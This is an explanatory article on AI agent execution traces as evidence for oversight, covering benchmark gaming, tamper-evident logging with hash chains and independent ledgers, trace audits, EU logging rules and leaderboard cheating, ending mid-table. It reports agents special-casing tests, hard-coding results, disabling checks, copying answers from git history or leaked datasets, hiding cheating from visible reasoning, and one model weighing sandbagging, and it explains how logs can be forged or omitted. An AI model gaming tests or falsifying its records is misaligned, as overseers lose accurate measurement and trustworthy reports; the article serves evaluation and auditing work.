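# Execution traces of AI agents: a resource for oversight and a channel for gaming

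## Execution traces and who reads them

An execution trace, also called a log, transcript or trajectory, is the stored record of one run of an AI agent. It contains the instructions the agent received, the text the model wrote, the commands it issued and their results, changes to its memory, any errors, and often the final score. People read traces to find out what an agent did, and increasingly use language models to read them. Traces are also useful to anyone who wants to raise the agent's score, because a detailed record of a failed test contains a lot of information about the test.

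An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It calls a tool such as a file editor, a web browser or a code interpreter, reads the result, and chooses what to do next. The model by itself only produces text. The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the code around the model that sets its prompts, carries out its tool calls, manages its memory and controls when the run ends. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the harness and the model together.

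A grader turns a finished run into a score. It can be a set of software tests, a rule that compares the answer with an expected string, another language model with written criteria, or a person. A benchmark is a collection of tasks with their graders. Because a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators often have the agent attempt each task several times, and each attempt produces its own trace.

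Research on these records is young. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies, all from 2024 or later. They describe agent logs as semi-structured, because the logging software records the type of step, which step it belongs to and which model ran in a fixed format, while questions, messages and retrieved documents go in as free text. Logs can also hold timings, costs and the permissions under which the agent acted. They warn that even a detailed log may not contain enough evidence for the conclusion somebody wants to draw.

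### What a trace contains

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide a trace into inputs, execution and outputs.

The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts: the task and its constraints, the available tools, the stopping conditions, and any standing instructions to the model. The benchmark supplies the task, the harness adds tools and limits, and the company that provides the model may add its own system prompt, so reconstructing exactly what the agent saw can take some work. A reviewer who suspects that the agent broke a rule needs that reconstruction to check what the rules were.

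An agent runs in a loop. The model writes a completion, often with visible reasoning, meaning the text it produces while working towards an answer or action. The completion usually triggers a tool call. The harness runs the call and feeds the result, including any error message, into the next step. The loop continues until the agent signals that it has finished or hits a limit on steps, time or cost. A run can take anywhere from a few calls to thousands, sometimes with sub-agents working in parallel.

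Memory complicates the loop. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, distinguish four places where an agent's information sits:

- the working context, which is what the model can see at that moment
- the session history, a full transcript outside the prompt
- persistent memory, which survives from one run to the next
- the environment, such as files and web pages

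The harness moves material between them. For instance, when the context fills up, it may replace older turns with a summary, which can leave out a user's instruction. Conventional traces log prompts and tool calls but omit much of this movement, so a reader may see that an agent didn't follow an instruction but not that the summary had left it out.

The outputs are the final submission and its grading. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, criteria and decision, because graders are a source of error. A model used as a grader may give different verdicts on the same work, and a strict matching rule may reject a correct answer. The agent's own closing statement is even weaker evidence. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends by saying it has booked the flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

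Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), records all this in one log file. According to AISI's documentation page *Log Files*, each log contains the task and model details, usage statistics, errors, and the input, output, target and score for every test case. The target is the expected answer. A reviewer needs it to check whether the grader was right, but anyone else who can open the file can see it too.

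### A date test with two endings

In this invented example, a small program has a function, `parse_date`, that turns text into calendar dates. One of its twelve tests fails, and a coding agent has to repair the function. The trace, much shortened, has six entries.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| 1. Inputs | Task: "`parse_date` rejects some valid dates. Repair it. Do not edit the tests." Tools: read a file, edit a file, run the tests. Limit: 30 steps. |
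| 2. Tool call and result | The agent runs the tests. Eleven pass. One fails: for `"29 Feb 2028"` the test expected 2028-02-29 and got the error "day out of range for month". |
| 3. Tool call and result | The agent opens `dates.py`. A table of month lengths gives February 28 days in every year. |
| 4. Visible reasoning and edit | The model writes a sentence about its plan and changes `dates.py`. |
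| 5. Tool call and result | The agent runs the tests again. All twelve pass. |
| 6. Submission and grading | The grader runs the same twelve tests on the submitted file. Score: 12 of 12. |

Everything turns on the edit. In one ending the agent repairs the parser, so that February has 29 days in leap years:

```
february = 29 if is_leap_year(year) else 28
```

In the other ending it leaves the month table alone and adds a special case for the tested date:

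```
if text == "29 Feb 2028":
    return date(2028, 2, 29)
```

The repaired parser also accepts 29 February 2032, while the special-cased parser still rejects it. Both score 12 of 12, so a person who has only the score cannot tell which one they are about to install. With the trace, they can open the edit and find the tested date written into the special-cased program, whether or not the visible reasoning confirms the suspicion.

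A careful look at the submitted file would have been enough here, but not if the agent had found a later version of the project with the correct leap-year rule and copied it. The file would then match the honest repair exactly, and only the tool call that opened the later version would distinguish the two runs. Kirgis and colleagues cite real agents that took their fixes from a project's git history, the stored record of its versions.

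Special-casing also happens in real evaluations. In December 2025, CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, reported on a search of its own evaluation logs with a model-based tool. The logs included 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of past bugs in open-source software. OpenAI's o4-mini had passed five of them by fitting its code to the tests. In one case, it was supposed to remove duplicate entries that made an internal check fail, but it disabled the check instead. The rate was low, about 1%, and CAISI found no such cases for the four other models in the comparison. CAISI's staff confirmed the successful cases by hand but acknowledge that the tool may have missed others.

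*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 30 programming projects, provides a larger example. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a lookup table of memorized test inputs.

### Gaming and held-out tasks

Gaming, or reward hacking, means raising the score without doing better at what the evaluator wants the score to measure. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines it similarly, as earning a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation process without completing the intended task. It treats specification gaming as the wider category, which covers satisfying the letter of an objective but not its purpose, whether or not a score is involved.

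Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. CAISI's *Background* to the log study argues that a run that violates the evaluator's intent undermines the validity of the measurement, whatever the model understood about the rules. The special-cased parser is gaming even if the model thought its whole job was to make the failing test pass. The general problem is older than AI. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

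Optimizers can game a score too. An optimizer is a person, program or model that changes an agent to raise its score, for instance by rewriting the prompts in its harness. Suppose that in the date example the agent had read `dates.py`, got sidetracked and run out of steps, leaving the score at 11 of 12. An optimizer could learn from the score only that one test failed. The trace would also show which date the test used, which answer it expected, the error message, and that the agent had seen the faulty month table but did not act on it.

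The optimizer could now add a line to the agent's prompt advising it to check calendar rules, including leap years, whenever a parser rejects valid input. Or it could add a line telling the agent to return 2028-02-29 for "29 Feb 2028". Either line may bring the score to 12, but only the advice might also help with other date programs. Both lines draw on the same two entries, and the optimizer could not have written either from the score alone. Automated optimizers already work from records this detailed. In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent rewrites harnesses after reading the code, scores and traces of every earlier candidate.

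The usual protection is to divide the tasks into a search set, whose scores and traces the optimizer may use, and a held-out set, which the evaluator keeps from the optimizer and uses only to measure the result. Lee and colleagues follow this practice and never show their optimizer results from the final test tasks. If the date program belongs to the search set, a prompt containing the stored answer gains a point there but nothing on the held-out programs.

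Zhao and colleagues apply the same idea within a single task. The agent can run one set of tests as often as it likes and never sees another set, which covers requirements from the same specification in combination. Their measure of gaming is the difference between the two pass rates:

Δ = s(visible) − s(held-out)

Suppose the date task had ten hidden dates, two of them leap days in other years. The repaired parser would pass all ten, so its gap would be 1 − 1 = 0. The special-cased parser would pass eight, so its gap would be 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

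The gap is a useful warning, but it does not identify the cause. An agent that sincerely tried to write the leap-year rule but mistakenly treated 2100 as a leap year could pass every visible test and fail a hidden one. Zhao and colleagues count every positive gap as reward hacking, and their cases range from lookup tables to programs whose features work individually but fail when combined. Someone still has to read the code or the trace to tell which kind of failure occurred.

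### Three kinds of reader

Reviewers read traces to judge how an agent behaved. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a language model first labels whole runs and individual actions as cheating or not. Staff also read transcripts by hand before AISI publishes capability results. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model analysed sometimes tried to cheat. The models often did not mention the cheating in their visible reasoning, and AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. When the reasoning is incomplete or omits the cheating, reviewers depend on a complete record of the agent's actions.

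The optimizer reads the same entries as the reviewer with a different aim, and may well be the same person. Anthropic advises developers to read transcripts regularly to learn whether a failed task was the agent's mistake or the grader's. A developer who does this is a reviewer while working out what went wrong, then an optimizer when they revise the prompt. Because one person can hold both roles, a rule about access to traces has to cover what people do with them afterwards.

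The agent under test should see only its inputs and the results of its own actions, but sometimes it can reach more. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic observed Claude gaining an unfair advantage by examining the git history from previous trials. In the date example, an agent that found the trace of an earlier attempt would see a working edit and its score, and could copy the edit without looking at the parser. This can happen without an optimizer. The later score would then measure how well the agent searches for old records, and if the earlier edit was the special case, copying would spread it to later attempts.

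Removing the dangerous parts of a trace can also remove the evidence a reviewer needs. In the date example, the dangerous parts are the tested date and the expected answer. A reviewer recognizes the special case because the date in the program matches the date in the test. Without the test entry, that line of code might pass for an odd but legitimate exception. Kirgis and colleagues propose anonymization and gated access for independent evaluators, which leaves open who gets access, when they may use it, and whether what they learn may go back into the agent. Under what conditions does keeping the full trace help the reviewer more than it helps an optimizer raise the score or an agent find the answer?

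## Recording a trace that can serve as evidence

A trace can settle a dispute about a run only if it contains every relevant event, attributes each one to the right person or program, and stays unchanged after the run. A reader must also be able to find the events that support a given claim about the run.

Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a constructed example in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The firm's written policy requires a grant for each email with an attachment. A grant is a permission from the firm's authorization server that names the recipient and the file, and a signed-in person has to approve it first. In March the agent sends a document to a press address. The agent's chat interface logs a confirmation under an employee's account, and the mail gateway logs the delivery, but the authorization server's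 log contains no matching grant. If that log is complete, the firm's claim is false. The logged confirmation doesn't change this, because the agent's own interface wrote it.

Nobody can judge two of the other emails. The firm lost an hour of the server's log in a storage migration, so nobody can tell whether a grant existed for the first. The second appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's, even though the agent's log carries a valid signature. A person may have sent that email, because the sending account is shared.

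Yue Zhao and colleagues advise settling four things before opening the logs: the policy and its version, the actions and dates the claim covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. If a claim is about every email, a single authenticated exception refutes it, but supporting it requires evidence that covers all of them.

### What the harness writes down

In most agent systems, the harness writes the trace by logging the model's text and the tool results as it handles them, so anything it fails to log is missing from the trace.

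*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a gap in SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for coding tasks. SWE-agent allows the model only one tool call at a time. If a reply contains several, SWE-agent rejects it and asks for just one, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5 as the model, rejections of this or one other kind left gaps in the records of 19 out of 28 runs, though each record still read as complete and orderly.

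More is lost when the harness moves information between the working context, session history, memory and environment. Shah and Kathrotia count eight kinds of transfer and propose that the harness write an entry at each one. Many of the fields in these entries are hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program computes from data and that change if the data changes.

| Transfer | What can go wrong | What to record |
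|---|---|---|
| Observation (a tool result enters the context) | Text on a web page works as an instruction | Source, trust level and hash of the text |
| Context assembly (rules and memories enter the prompt) | No control enforces a written rule | Hashes of the rules and memories; which control enforces which rule |
| Compaction (a summary replaces older turns) | The summary omits a user's instruction | Instructions kept and dropped; a pointer to the full transcript |
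| Memory write | Unverified text becomes a stored fact | Source, writer and the result of any check |
| Consolidation (the harness merges memories) | A claim loses the limits on its use, or goes stale | Source entries; entries replaced or withdrawn |
| Action | The agent does something nobody authorized | Tool, arguments, time, approval, and how often the agent has used that approval |
| Rollback (the harness restores an earlier state) | Part of the abandoned state survives | Matching identifiers for files, transcript, memory and server cache |
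| Delegation (a sub-agent takes over a task) | Faults spread to the sub-agent | Task, permissions and returned result |

In one test suite that Shah and Kathrotia cite, compaction methods kept on average only 17% of the constraints users had set. In another study, consolidation kept a claim but dropped its source's restrictions in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. When a new memory overwrites an old one, a log that points only to the current memory file can't show what the agent relied on before the change. The harness has to keep the old text, or at least its hash and a pointer to a stored copy.

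The server that runs the model keeps a cache of text it has already processed, and material from an abandoned attempt can remain there after a rollback. In 25 of 63 audited cases, this cached material changed a later decision even though the request no longer contained the discarded text, so an auditor who read only the prompts would not detect the problem.

To test whether the extra fields matter, Shah and Kathrotia ran 240 multi-step trajectories, half of them with inserted faults. Using only a log of tool calls, they detected 16.7% of the faulty runs. Using their full transfer records, they detected 98.3%, with no false alarms, and identified the exact step where the fault began in the same share of faulty runs. Without the fields that link each piece of text to its source, they identified the right step in only 48.3%. The experiment shows that some faults are nearly undetectable from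 a log of tool calls. It provides little evidence about detection rates in live systems, because the inserted faults were of the kinds these fields are designed to record.

Recording added little overhead. A record averaged 524 bytes, or about half a megabyte per thousand transfers, and took well under a millisecond to write. However, a thousand screenshots can take up hundreds of megabytes or more, and checking whether a summary has preserved the meaning of an instruction requires a separate model call.

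### Common formats

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting data about running software. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation that can point to the operation that started it. Its conventions for generative AI standardize the field names for model calls and tool calls, so different monitoring products can read the same records. According to Shah and Kathrotia, these spans cover timestamps, the role of each component and tool-call identifiers, but omit trust labels, the constraints lost in compaction, what each memory was derived from, the number of times an agent has used an approval, and the link between a rollback and the server's cache. In the fault experiment, spans of this kind caught 23.3% of the faulty runs and wrongly flagged 35% of the clean ones, partly because they held no durable record of approvals. A team can keep the format and add the missing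 fields, since spans can carry the transfer records too.

The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect log format is designed for evaluations. It keeps each test case's input, output, expected answer and score in one file, along with usage statistics and errors, which makes it well suited to checking a grader. But Inspect both runs the evaluation and writes the log, so a reader can't confirm from the file alone that Inspect captured everything.

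*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a research prototype whose event record has eight fields: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the sources the agent had consulted, the versions of the code, and any delegation from another agent. Recording the proposed and executed actions separately helps with attribution, because the harness or a tool may change a command before it runs. The structure also makes the record easier to search. In a test on synthetic logs, every result of a structured query for policy checks was relevant, compared with about 1% of text search results.

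The prototype leaves out the model's visible reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because providers may forbid logging it, though other designs include it. There is also disagreement about recording an action's arguments, the details that determine its effect. Yue Zhao and colleagues point out that a draft internet standard for agent identity requires a log to name the requested action but not its arguments. A log could meet that minimum by recording that the agent sent an email, without recording the recipient.

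### Storage the agent cannot reach

Even a detailed trace format offers little protection if an agent can edit the file that holds its trace. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, put the trace in an append-only store in an isolated environment. Agents can send events to the store but cannot modify or read what it already holds, so they also cannot look up earlier attempts there.

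The store keeps three kinds of event in chronological order: the agent's operations, its reasoning and plans, and the data it exchanges with outside resources. Rules pick out risky pending actions, and a language model then checks them against the preceding trace. On 149 test runs, this method flagged 72.8% of the unsafe runs, compared with 81.5% when the model audited every action. It used about 31% as many tokens as the full audit. Of its 59 detections, 14 depended solely on the model provider refusing to process the audit request, which Zhang and colleagues counted as a detection.

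None of this measures how secure the store is. Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers can't tamper with the trace, and their benchmark test replayed runs that other researchers had published. The store also doesn't guarantee that its entries are accurate. A compromised agent can write misleading reasoning, and an agent that could alter its own recording code could falsify an event before it reached the store.

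*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the operator controls the append-only log. An administrator may be able to replace the whole file.

### The hash chain

A hash chain makes such replacement detectable. Each entry receives a hash that depends on its own content and on the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Real systems mostly use SHA-256, a standard function with 256-bit outputs. To make the arithmetic easy to follow, we can use a toy function that represents each entry by a number and defines H(h, e) as the remainder of 10h + e divided by 97.

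This example uses four entries from the date-parser run, in the version where the agent special-cased the tested date. The number 58 stands for that edit. Someone later replaces it with 40, which stands for a real leap-year fix.

| Entry | Number | Original hash | Hash after the forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Task and rules | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 2. First test run, 11 of 12 pass | 34 | 50 | 50 |
| 3. Edit to `dates.py` | 58, forged as 40 | 73 | 55 |
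| 4. Second test run, 12 of 12 pass | 12 | 63 | 77 |

The original chain starts from h₀ = 0:

```
h1 = 10 ×  0 + 21 =  21, remainder 21
h2 = 10 × 21 + 34 = 244, remainder 50
h3 = 10 × 50 + 58 = 558, remainder 73
h4 = 10 × 73 + 12 = 742, remainder 63
```

If the forger changes only the entry, a verifier who recomputes the chain gets 55 at entry 3 but finds 73 in the file, so they know the problem starts there. A more careful forger also replaces the last two hashes with 55 and 77. The file is then consistent, so nothing inside it reveals the change. But an outside evaluator who saved the last hash when the run ended has 63, which doesn't match the 77 at the end of the file. The saved hash also exposes deletions at the end. If entry 4 is removed, the chain is still valid but ends in 73 instead of 63.

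The toy function is easy to defeat, since changing entry 4 to 95 brings the last hash back to 63. With SHA-256, finding such a substitute is infeasible in practice.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple working hash chain, which a verifier replays to report the first mismatch. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorizing agents' actions, lets operators copy the latest hash to an outside store. Operators can also delete personal data and still verify the chain, because it covers hashes of the sensitive content rather than the encrypted content itself.

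Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their hashes on a blockchain, which suits parties who haven't agreed on who should hold them. They first combine a batch of events into a Merkle tree by hashing each event, then hashing the results in pairs until a single value remains. Anyone with that value can confirm that an event belongs to the batch without seeing the others. In tests on synthetic workloads, the system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and split history. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing the hashes for 100,000 events in batches of 100 cost $2.30. An attacker who takes over the machine can still rewrite events recorded after the last published hash, so publishing more often leaves fewer events exposed.

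### What a valid chain leaves unproved

Suppose the harness wrote 40 into entry 3 during the run, even though the agent had made the special-case edit. The chain would end in 77 from the start, the evaluator would save 77, and every later check would pass. Similarly, if the agent had first opened a later version of the project and the harness never logged that call, the four logged entries would still produce 63.

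Dai and colleagues tested both omission and fabrication on aider, a coding harness to which they had added a hash chain. In 14 runs they made it leave the model's reply out of the trace, and in another 14 they made it record a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Yue Zhao and colleagues prove the point about omissions in general terms. An agent that sends only approved emails can have the same log as one that also sends an unapproved email but leaves it out of the log. Any rule based only on this log must give the same verdict in both cases, so it can never establish that a person approved every email. Signatures don't help, because both logs carry valid ones.

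A second record helps if it comes from a program that the harness doesn't control. Dai and colleagues built one, called a ledger, that records activity at two points a harness can't avoid. One part logs all traffic between the harness and the model, and the other logs which processes start and which files change. A program then compares the ledger with the harness's own record. Anything found only in the ledger may have been omitted from the harness's record, and anything found only in the harness's record may have been fabricated.

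In the cleanest test, on 84 runs with the comparison rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records. On an earlier set, the rules chosen beforehand flagged 37 of 115 clean records, mostly because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model and so never enters that part of the ledger. All tasks were short, with a limit of seven minutes.

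The two recording points expose different kinds of falsification. Dai and colleagues also built a harness that changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it, so the log of model traffic also contained the false result. But the process log held the test program's exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

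An operator could still rewrite the ledger, but for these runs the model provider had kept its own copies of all 708 model calls, and they matched the ledger exactly. Such checks are uncommon. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

### From a claim to the event behind it

Even a complete and authentic trace can be hard to use when it runs to thousands of entries. A reviewer usually starts from the agent's conclusion and wants to know what supports it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026), which is unrelated to the ledger of Dai and colleagues, describes a tool for finding that support. The tool runs beside an unmodified agent session and turns the trace into a graph with three layers.

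The lowest layer preserves messages, tool calls and results, with pointers back to the original transcript. It also marks rows the program couldn't interpret instead of dropping them. In the next layer, each evidence node groups closely related records, such as a command and its output, or represents a file or plot. Workflow nodes then group evidence nodes into phases such as inspection, validation or a final claim. Labelled links between nodes show, for example, that a command *uses* a file and *produces* a table, that a change is *checked by* a test, or that a result *supports* a claim.

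One of the two case studies shows why the links matter. An agent added a shortest-path function to NetworkX, a Python graph library. The first version passed its tests. The agent then checked how existing functions handle missing nodes, added a guard and a regression test, and reran the tests. The final status showed one passing run, but the graph separated the two rounds and showed which test covered which behaviour. For the special-cased date parser, following the links back from "repaired" would lead to a test run that covered only one leap day.

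Kim and colleagues report no measurements of accuracy or time saved. Ordinary code extracts the bottom layer, but a language model chooses the groupings and links, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that its choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. A *supports* link is therefore a suggestion about where to look, and the reviewer still has to open the linked record.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

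The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems. An agent counts as high-risk mainly if it is used for one of the sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, or is part of a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be designed so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a copy of the text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists three purposes: the recorded events must help to identify risks or substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the organization using the system monitor its operation.

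Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

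None of these duties applies yet. In amendments of 8 July 2026, the European Union set the start at 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The amendments left the wording of the three articles unchanged, but they contain two provisions that may narrow their reach:

- Systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
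- For AI in regulated products, the Commission may limit specific requirements, including those in Articles 12 and 19, where product law already gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the details.

Yue Zhao and colleagues object to relying on Article 12 because it requires recording but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who must write them. A provider could keep every log from its harness for six months and still be unable to show that a person approved every email. Technical standards may add detail. As of September 2026, an international standard on AI system logging was at the final-draft stage, and a European one was awaiting approval.

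## What traces reveal that scores hide

Most agent benchmarks report only the share of tasks an agent passed, and people rely on that number to decide which agent to buy, fund or release. Kirgis and colleagues argue that such a decision depends on three inferences: that the score reflects what the agent can do, that the agent would do as well in real work, and that it would work safely. They read hundreds of traces and collected published cases in which one of these inferences was false.

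One agent had to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper by running the paper's code. It took the result from text files stored with the code without running the scripts, but still received credit for reproducing the figure. Scores can also be too low. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark for reproducing published results, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numbers and understated the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%.

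The second inference failed on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from past software bugs. METR, which tests AI models, found that project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass the benchmark's tests, often because the code was hard to read or didn't follow the project's standards. The third failed in a study of web agents that managed code repositories and shop orders under a written safety policy. The agents broke the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully.

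A collection of known failures can't tell anyone how often scores mislead. Kirgis and colleagues therefore also went through one benchmark task by task.

### Half the tasks in τ-Bench Airline

τ-Bench Airline, developed by the company Sierra, tests customer service agents. A second language model plays a customer who wants, say, to cancel a flight. The agent has to talk to this customer, look up and change bookings in a database, and follow the airline's policy document. Each of the 50 tasks has an answer key that lists the correct actions.

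A customer service agent that handles a request correctly only some of the time isn't much use, so evaluators usually report pass^k, the share of tasks an agent would get right in all of k attempts:

pass^k = (1/T) Σᵢ C(cᵢ, k) / C(nᵢ, k)

T is the number of tasks, nᵢ is the number of recorded attempts at task i, cᵢ is the number that succeeded, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts, drawn at random from the recorded ones, all succeeded. If an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts at a task, the task contributes C(9, 5) / C(10, 5) = 126 / 252 = 0.5 for k = 5, although the agent's single-attempt success rate is 90%. A task with four or fewer successes contributes 0. A fault that makes the grader reject even a few correct attempts therefore lowers pass^5 a lot.

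Kirgis and colleagues had traces from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all run in the same simple harness. They first looked for suspicious patterns in the scores: tasks with a success rate below 5% across all agents, and tasks where the more capable agents failed relatively often. From the traces of these tasks they developed a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault:

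1. Did the grader mark the run as a failure?
2. Did the agent comply with the written policy?
3. Did it reasonably satisfy the customer's instructions?
4. Does a fault in the benchmark explain the failure? The answer key may contradict the policy or the database, or the customer's instructions may allow several readings.

Under the rubric, a problem counts as a benchmark fault only when four answers are yes. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rubric through Docent, a tool for searching traces with language models. They had to cite evidence from the transcript for each verdict, and the researchers then checked every task by hand.

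They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy didn't allow. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and the remaining eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one of those, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price.

Removing the faulty tasks, exactly half of the total, raised the average pass^5 of the 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. These two averages imply a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, which means agents almost never got one right five times in a row.

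Part of the rise in the average score comes from how the faulty tasks were found. The search started from tasks that nearly every agent failed, and the rubric was applied only to failed runs, so it couldn't detect a fault that let a bad run pass. The remaining tasks may also have been easier than the 25 removed tasks would be if corrected. The individual faults are better evidence than the doubled average, because an agent cannot both obey the policy and match an answer key that violates it.

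Critics of log analysis object that model judges don't remove the need for evaluation, since somebody now has to evaluate the judge. The τ-Bench figures partly support this. The hand check confirmed 23 of the 35 tasks that GPT-5 flagged and 24 of the 33 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged. Without that check, the researchers would have thrown out 12 sound tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, or 9 with Claude. People disagree too. A team at Amazon had separately checked the same benchmark and flagged 24 tasks, only 20 of which were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list.

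Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specified behaviour in a trace is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model can be a poor agent and still read traces competently. They add that reading a few traces closely costs less than running more tests and yields more information. The reply works for τ-Bench because 50 tasks are few enough for people to check every verdict. One judge missed only two of the faulty tasks and the other missed one, which made them useful for deciding where to look. With thousands of traces, nobody can check every verdict by hand, so the judge's mistakes carry over into the result.

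The study also tested whether pass^5 predicts how an agent treats insistent customers. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to press for an exception to the policy. A judge counted the cases in which the agent gave in and granted an undeserved credit, refund or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their pass^5 was roughly the same, so an airline comparing them on that score alone would have missed the difference.

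### What turned up in 21,730 runs

τ-Bench is one benchmark with an unusually large number of faulty tasks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, cover far more ground. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, for a total of 21,730 runs at a cost of about $40,000. They also published all the traces, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. The two studies are not independent, since Kirgis and Kapoor worked on both. Both used Docent, whose maker, Transluce, employs two of Kirgis's co-authors.

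Kapoor and colleagues used Docent on four of the nine benchmarks. On three of these, they applied rubrics to 1,634 transcripts to find shortcuts, violated instructions, failed tool calls, obstacles in the environment, and cases where agents checked or corrected their own work. They read a sample of the flagged transcripts to see how often the tool was right. Because this sample included only flagged transcripts, it can't be used to estimate how much the tool missed.

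Traces from AssistantBench, which asks questions that require web research, revealed eight cases in which an agent had found the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, or in a research paper. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, some agents hard-coded plausible results to pass the tests.

Other findings suggested that scores were too low. AssistantBench has a rule against guessing, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer because it wasn't sure it had enough information. The benchmark also requires a blank answer when the agent finds nothing, while the harness required some answer plus a failure marker. Some models then explained why they were abstaining, and the grader marked the explanation wrong. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on the three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing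 browser or a missing file, though some of those runs might have failed anyway.

τ-Bench's official repository included a harness that gave the model a few sample conversations to learn from, and some of those were actual tasks from the benchmark. This leak was not apparent from the scores. Kapoor and colleagues noticed it in the traces after they had already run the evaluations, and they had to discard the results.

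Researchers found agents that paid for flights with the wrong credit card. Web benchmarks typically give a zero to both an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a customer's card number while trying, although a company would much prefer the agent that declines.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that an agent's route to a right answer matters because a benchmark exists to predict how the agent will perform elsewhere. An agent that copies an answer from a published dataset has shown that it can search, but a customer's new question has no published answer key. This is their response to the objection that only outcomes matter, and that an employer may not care whether a bug fix came from careful debugging or a web search. For the eight AssistantBench cases, their response seems right.

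The objection is stronger for harmful actions. A grader could check which card the agent charged by inspecting the booking database, without the trace. Scores could include many of the harmful errors this way, once somebody thinks to test for them. But some differences between runs don't affect the outcome. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 considered in its visible reasoning whether to underperform on a capability test, then answered honestly. A run in which the model never considered this would produce the same answers and score.

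### Cheating by developers and by models

In these studies, researchers chose or built the harnesses. On a public leaderboard, companies submit their own agents, and a high rank is good advertising. *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks*, an audit from 2026, used Meerkat to search thousands of traces and reported at least 28 submissions affected by cheating across nine benchmarks. The audit distinguishes cheating by the developer of a harness from cheating by the model.

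The difference affects what an evaluator should do. If a developer has put answers in the harness, every score from that submission is suspect, even if the model itself doesn't cheat. If a model finds a leaked answer in one run, the evaluator can discard that run and keep the others.

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out on a computer's command line, draw the line in the same place. They speak of cheating when a submitter alters the benchmark to gain an advantage or gives the agent information about specific tasks. They reserve the term reward hacking for exploits by the model, most often finding the solution online. They have described four incidents:

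| Agent (company) | What happened | The company's explanation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OB-1 (OpenBlock), 2025 | Changed the time limits | It did not know this was cheating | Resubmitted and returned to the leaderboard |
| OB-1 (OpenBlock), later | Stored encrypted solutions in the agent | Public apology | Removed |
| Pilot (QuantFlow) | Uploaded each task's test folder while setting up the agent | An accident in adapting its internal testing code | Removed and invited to resubmit |
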